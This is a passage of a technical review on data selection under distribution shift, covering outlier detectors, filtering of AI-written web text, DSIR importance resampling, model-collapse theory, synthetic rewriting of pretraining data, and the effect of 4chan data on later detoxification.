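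The method accepted only 1.9% of shifted images in the CIFAR-100 test, compared with 7.8% for the WOODS variant. When the shifted inputs were texture images, its sorting step missed 30% of them and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the target images. If 10% of the pool was shifted, as in the main experiments, about a third of the candidate outliers were target images. The second classifier can evidently tolerate many such mistakes, at least when the shifted images all come from one dataset.

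Because this filter uses the classifier's own prediction as the label, the inputs most likely to receive confident wrong pseudo-labels are among the hardest for it to find. If a network assigns a truck a probability close to 1 of being a horse, the loss for the label "horse" is close to zero, and so is the gradient. The truck then gets much the same score as an easily recognised horse.

Accuracy on the target task, CIFAR-100, was 73.7% with Du and colleagues' method and 74.8% with WOODS, compared with 76.0% for ordinary training without a pool. Ordinary training used all 50,000 labelled images and the other two only 25,000, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that the pool did harm, but there is no sign that it helped either. The detectors are mainly useful for rejecting shifted inputs after deployment. A team could also use one to clean the pool before semi-supervised training, but the confident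 mistakes would still be a problem.

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) tested WOODS on photographs of plant diseases and called its assumption of an unlabelled mixture the most realistic of any method in the study. But the researchers built the pool themselves by adding images from an ImageNet-based outlier dataset to plant photographs. Katz-Samuels and colleagues also used known shifted images to choose their training settings, which a team with only an unsorted pool could not do.

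## What is done when the mixed data are web-scale text and images?

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, so the text provides both the inputs and the labels. Because nobody has to annotate it, developers can train on billions of web pages, far more than anyone could check by hand. The target is usually a narrower kind of text, such as well-edited prose or scientific papers, and pages that differ from it are shifted samples.

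### What stands in for a record of origin

A web crawler stores each page with its address and download date. These show where and when the page was online, but not who wrote it or whether a program did. One site may host work by thousands of writers, and other sites may copy it.

Machine-generated text has made this gap more important. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training.

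A page's web address is a weak guide to this kind of shift. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers of centrality, based on links from other sites. The share of pages with AI text was 27.5% in the least central tier and 11.6% in the most central one. Keeping only the most central tier would discard over 97% of the pages and still leave AI text in the data.

The crawl date is more reliable, because a page downloaded in 2021 cannot contain the output of a later model. For this reason, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, kept only pages crawled before 2023. This filter also excludes everything people have written since.

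Detectors of AI text can estimate the fraction of contaminated pages better than they can identify individual ones. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI pages and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 24% of pages contain AI text, deleting the flagged pages lowers that share to about 3%, but 15% of the deleted pages are human-written. Real detectors can do much worse. One that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only 15% of the machine-written text in a benchmark of languages other than English. *SynthSentry* (2026), which tries to find synthetic text in training sets, reports mixed results from tests too small to support firm conclusions.

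Quality classifiers don't use a sample's origin. The developers of GPT-3, an early large language model, trained a classifier to tell Wikipedia and books from ordinary web text. It gives each page a score $f$ between 0 and 1, and the page is kept if $f>1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is a random number. *DsDm* (2024), which applied the method to another web collection, draws $\beta$ from a Lomax distribution. With GPT-3's shape parameter, a page scoring 0.9 has a 42% chance of being kept, and a page scoring 0.5 has less than a 3% chance. A fluent machine-written page may therefore pass more easily than a clumsy human one. For images, Mayilvahanan and colleagues similarly trained classifiers to find drawings in LAION, using hand-labelled pictures as the reference.

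### Importance resampling

A page can look like good prose without belonging to a collection whose overall mix of topics and styles matches the target. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) address this in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* with an algorithm called DSIR. It needs a raw collection and a reference corpus from the target, and works as follows:

1. The program lists the words and pairs of adjacent words in each text. "Alice is eating" gives three words and two pairs.
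2. It assigns each word or pair to one of 10,000 numbered buckets, so that a text $x$ becomes a list of counts $z_j(x)$.
3. It measures how often each bucket occurs in the reference corpus ($p_j$) and in the raw collection ($q_j$).
4. It gives every raw text the weight

$$w(x)=\prod_j\left(\frac{p_j}{q_j}\right)^{z_j(x)}$$

5. It draws the desired number of texts without replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

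Suppose "species" is four times as common in the reference corpus as in the raw collection, "click" is a tenth as common, and all other words are equally common in both. A text with "species" twice gets a weight of 16, a text with each word once gets 0.4, and a text with "click" twice gets 0.01. Weights can differ much more in longer texts. A passage of 128 words has 127 pairs of adjacent words, and if each of these 255 words and pairs is 5% more common in the reference corpus, the weight is about 250,000.

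Xie and colleagues used DSIR to pick 51.2 million passages from the Pile, a large text collection, with Wikipedia and books as the reference. A model trained on them averaged 82.3% on GLUE, a set of language tests, compared with 80.3% for random passages and 79.9% for the GPT-3 method. The GPT-3 method may have scored lower because the makers of the Pile had already used it. Always taking the passages with the highest weights gave 81.4%, so DSIR's random draw seems to preserve some useful variety.

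The reference corpus serves as a trusted sample, so a poor choice can lower performance. When Xie and colleagues selected text for one task and tested on another, the worst choice for each task lowered the score by an average of 6%. DSIR also compares only words, so a machine-written article with the vocabulary of an encyclopaedia gets a high weight. If the reference corpus contains machine-written text, DSIR will give more weight to other machine-written text.

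### The theory of strong model collapse

Synthetic text that gets past every filter can still harm later models trained on it, an effect commonly called "model collapse." *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) defines synthetic data as any training data whose distribution differs from that of the test data, so the term covers shifted samples in general, whether or not a machine produced them.

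They analyse linear regression with $d$ input features. The correct label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The synthetic samples have the same inputs but use different weights in the sum, and $c^2$ is the average squared gap that this creates between the two labels. For pooled training on $n$ samples, of which a fraction $\varepsilon$ is synthetic, the expected squared error on the target in large samples is

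$$\frac{d}{n-d}\Big[\sigma^2+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)c^2\Big]+\varepsilon^2c^2$$

Adding data shrinks the first term but not the second, the squared bias. At any fixed contamination fraction, the error therefore levels off at $\varepsilon^2c^2$. Dohmatob and colleagues call this plateau strong model collapse.

Their abstract gives 1% as an example of a harmful share, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites the result with 0.1%. Every fixed share produces a plateau, so neither number is a threshold. The error can be small even when collapse occurs. With $d=100$ and $\sigma^2=c^2=1$, replacing 1% of 10,000 real samples with synthetic ones raises the error by 2%. With 100 million samples, the error is about 100 times what it would be with real data alone, but that is only 0.0001.

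The formula also predicts the small-scale dip when synthetic samples are added to a fixed set of real ones. The table gives the error for 10,000 real samples and the same $d$ and $\sigma^2$.

| Synthetic samples added | Contamination fraction | Error, $c^2=0.1$ | Error, $c^2=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
| 500 | 4.8% | 0.0099 | 0.0123 |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 0.0101 | 0.0182 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.0302 | 0.2563 |

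Dohmatob and colleagues find that even when each sample's origin is known and the training objective weights real and synthetic samples separately, performance still plateaus at any fixed weight on the synthetic samples. As in the threshold example, the best weight for synthetic samples approaches zero as the amount of data grows.

Their experiments support the theory unevenly. The error levelled off in small networks trained on handwritten digits with synthetic labels from another network, and this plateau faded only as the synthetic share approached zero. They also trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on children's stories mixed with stories generated by a model of the same size. The synthetic stories slowed improvement, but the researchers expect a plateau eventually rather than reporting one. The "real" stories also came from a language model, the larger Mixtral, so the experiment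 did not test human-written text.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight different meanings of "model collapse". They object most to experiments that discard all earlier data and train each new model only on its predecessor's output. On the web, new synthetic text joins the old text. Several studies that let data accumulate this way found that the error stays bounded over many rounds.

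That objection is convincing against the early experiments but doesn't address much of *Strong Model Collapse*, where collapse can occur after one round of training even with real data in the mixture. A bounded error can also be higher than the error without synthetic data. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves expect that models will lose some rare kinds of real data and that the relation between data size and performance may change.

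The more important assumption is that $c^2$ stays fixed as the data grow. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) studies generators fitted by maximum likelihood to data that accumulate over the rounds. Under standard statistical assumptions, these generators can avoid collapse even if the share of real data approaches zero, as long as there are enough samples for the number of rounds. The paper also gives examples outside those assumptions where collapse happens arbitrarily quickly. A synthetic source therefore need not produce a plateau if it becomes more accurate with more data, but it will if its error persists.

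Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested single-round training at a larger scale in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their natural data came from unfiltered Common Crawl. Some of the synthetic data were web pages that a language model had rephrased, and the rest were newly generated textbooks.

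Replacing a third of the web text with rephrased text let models reach the same loss with 5 to 10 times less training at larger data budgets. The best share of rephrased text settled near 30%. Textbooks were riskier, since a mixture with 67% textbooks did worse than web text alone, and one with 33% did better only after about 20 billion tokens.

Kang and colleagues conclude that these results refute some claims about model collapse. The results show that synthetic text can help, but they don't contradict the theorem, because Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the real training data follow the test distribution. Kang and colleagues trained on raw web pages and tested on a collection of mostly curated text, so their natural data were shifted too, and rephrasing may have moved them closer to the target. They found that the word frequencies of the raw web text were closest to those of the test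 sets, which counts against this explanation, but word frequencies are a crude measure of distance.

### Weighting real and synthetic data

Two theoretical papers calculate how much weight to give real data in repeated rounds of training when each sample's origin is known. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that the best weight is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, if each round has equal amounts of real and synthetic data. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) finds the same weight for linear models that fit all their training data, and a weight of at least one half in the other settings it covers.

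A simple case shows where the number comes from. Suppose each round brings $n$ new real measurements of an unknown mean and $n$ synthetic ones centred on the previous estimate. If the real average gets the weight $w$, the variance of the estimate, in units of $\sigma^2/n$, settles at the value $V$ that satisfies

$$V=w^2+(1-w)^2(1+V)$$

$V$ is smallest at $w=0.618$, where it is also 0.618. Discarding the synthetic data gives $V=1$, and pooling everything gives 0.667. Knowing the origins therefore lowers $V$ by only 7% compared with pooling, because the synthetic data have no lasting bias. If they did, knowing the origins would help far more.

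Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) propose a remedy for training text of unknown origin in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*. They train a detector of machine-written text and use its scores to decide how often to sample each training text. In tests with two families of small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, this prevented collapse and also improved performance when there was enough human text. The method should work only as well as the detector recognises text from the generators in the mixture.

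### Rewriting as augmentation

Rephrasing a web page with a language model is a form of data augmentation. It changes a text far more than cropping changes a photograph, and it also changes the label, because the text is the label. Rewriting a careless forum post and a news report as encyclopaedia articles can remove much of the difference in their style, but a false medical claim can survive the rewriting. The rewriting model may also correct errors or add its own, and its style introduces a new distribution shift. This may be why Kang and colleagues found that rephrased text alone was no better than ordinary web text, although mixtures of the two were better.

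Some teams rewrite text without selecting for quality. Kang and colleagues took their pages from the unfiltered crawl, and *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) rephrases every document in its training set for a model with 300 million parameters. Other teams select text with a quality classifier. *RePro* (2025) keeps an original or a rewrite only if it scores above a threshold. *Recycling the Web* (2025) also filters both, and training on its mixture matched training on twice as much high-quality web text. About 82% of the rewrites it added came from pages that the filter would normally reject.

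*Recycling the Web* also found almost no relation between a page's quality scores before and after rewriting. This helps teams that want more text, but it means a filter applied after rewriting can no longer use clumsy writing as a sign that the source may be bad.

Roberts and colleagues ran the largest controlled test. They used SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, to rewrite text as tutorials, tables, question-and-answer lists and mathematical explanations. From small training runs, they predicted the best share of rewrites for larger runs, counting the compute used for rewriting. The predicted share rose from under 10% with the least compute to 32% with the most. They then trained models with 22 billion parameters on about 75 billion tokens (inferred from their compute formula), using 0%, 32%, 50% and 100% rewrites, and the 32% mixture did best.

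They measured success in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. The 32% mixture lowered this from 1.061 to 0.983 on average over 16 sources. A third of that gain came from program code, where bits per byte fell from 1.106 to 0.694. On two samples of ordinary web text, the mixture was very slightly worse than natural text alone. SmolLM2 had been trained on large collections of code, so the rewrites probably passed on some of its knowledge. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) warns of such "distillation effects" when nothing requires a rewrite to stay faithful to its source.

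A second experiment by Roberts and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of augmentation. They limited the natural text to 5 billion tokens and trained the rewriting model on those same tokens, so the rewrites could add little knowledge from elsewhere. The best mixture of originals and rewrites still beat natural text alone at every model size up to 3 billion parameters. Repeating the natural text began to harm the largest model after three passes. Rewriting therefore seems to help partly as cropping and flipping images do, by making scarce data more varied.

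Leaked test questions could also make rewriting look better than it is. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) checked for this and found 735 suspicious documents per billion tokens of rewritten text, compared with 841 in the source text. But the check matches exact sequences of ten tokens, so it can miss a leaked question and answer that have been rephrased.

None of these runs tested whether rewriting removes the harm from an unidentified source. The researchers set the share of rewritten text, and none compared how much rewriting helps on a clean corpus with how much it helps on a deliberately contaminated one. The GPT-2 and textbook experiments did not test augmentation as a remedy, but they come closest to measuring the harm itself, because training treated every document alike while the researchers knew which ones were synthetic.

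### When undesirable text helps

Removing every undesirable source may not be the best policy either. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter language models on C4, a filtered web collection, plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in five-point steps, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture.

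They then tried to make the models less toxic. One method, steering, finds directions in the network's internal signals that correspond to toxicity and shifts the signals away from those directions as the model generates text. The table compares models trained with no 4chan data and with 10% 4chan data. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and the loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better for both.

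| Treatment after training | Toxicity, 0% 4chan | Loss, 0% 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the model trained without them. With weak steering, however, it was less toxic than the other model was with strong steering, and it predicted ordinary text better. Toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan posts made up 10% of the training data. It rose again at higher shares but stayed below that of the model trained without 4chan. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, gave a similar curve, with the lowest toxicity at 10% or 15%, depending on the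 test.

Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores concepts. If its training data contain little toxic text, the network may represent toxicity along nearly the same direction as unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity damages those concepts too. More examples make the direction for toxicity more separate. In support of this, simple classifiers detected toxicity from the internal activations more accurately in a model trained with 25% 4chan data than in one trained without it.

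The fall and rise in toxicity resemble the dip in De Silva and colleagues' experiments, which also combined a fixed amount of wanted data with a growing amount of another kind, but the cause is different. In those small-scale experiments, a few shifted samples lowered the target error directly by reducing variance. Here, toxicity before treatment rose steadily up to a 20% share, and the loss on ordinary text was slightly higher at 10% than at 0%. The closer parallel is general knowledge, which a moderate amount of 4chan text improved on a standard test without any treatment. Toxicity fell only after someone intervened, and steering requires labelled examples of toxic and harmless text, so a team that could not tell the two apart would be left with the more toxic model.
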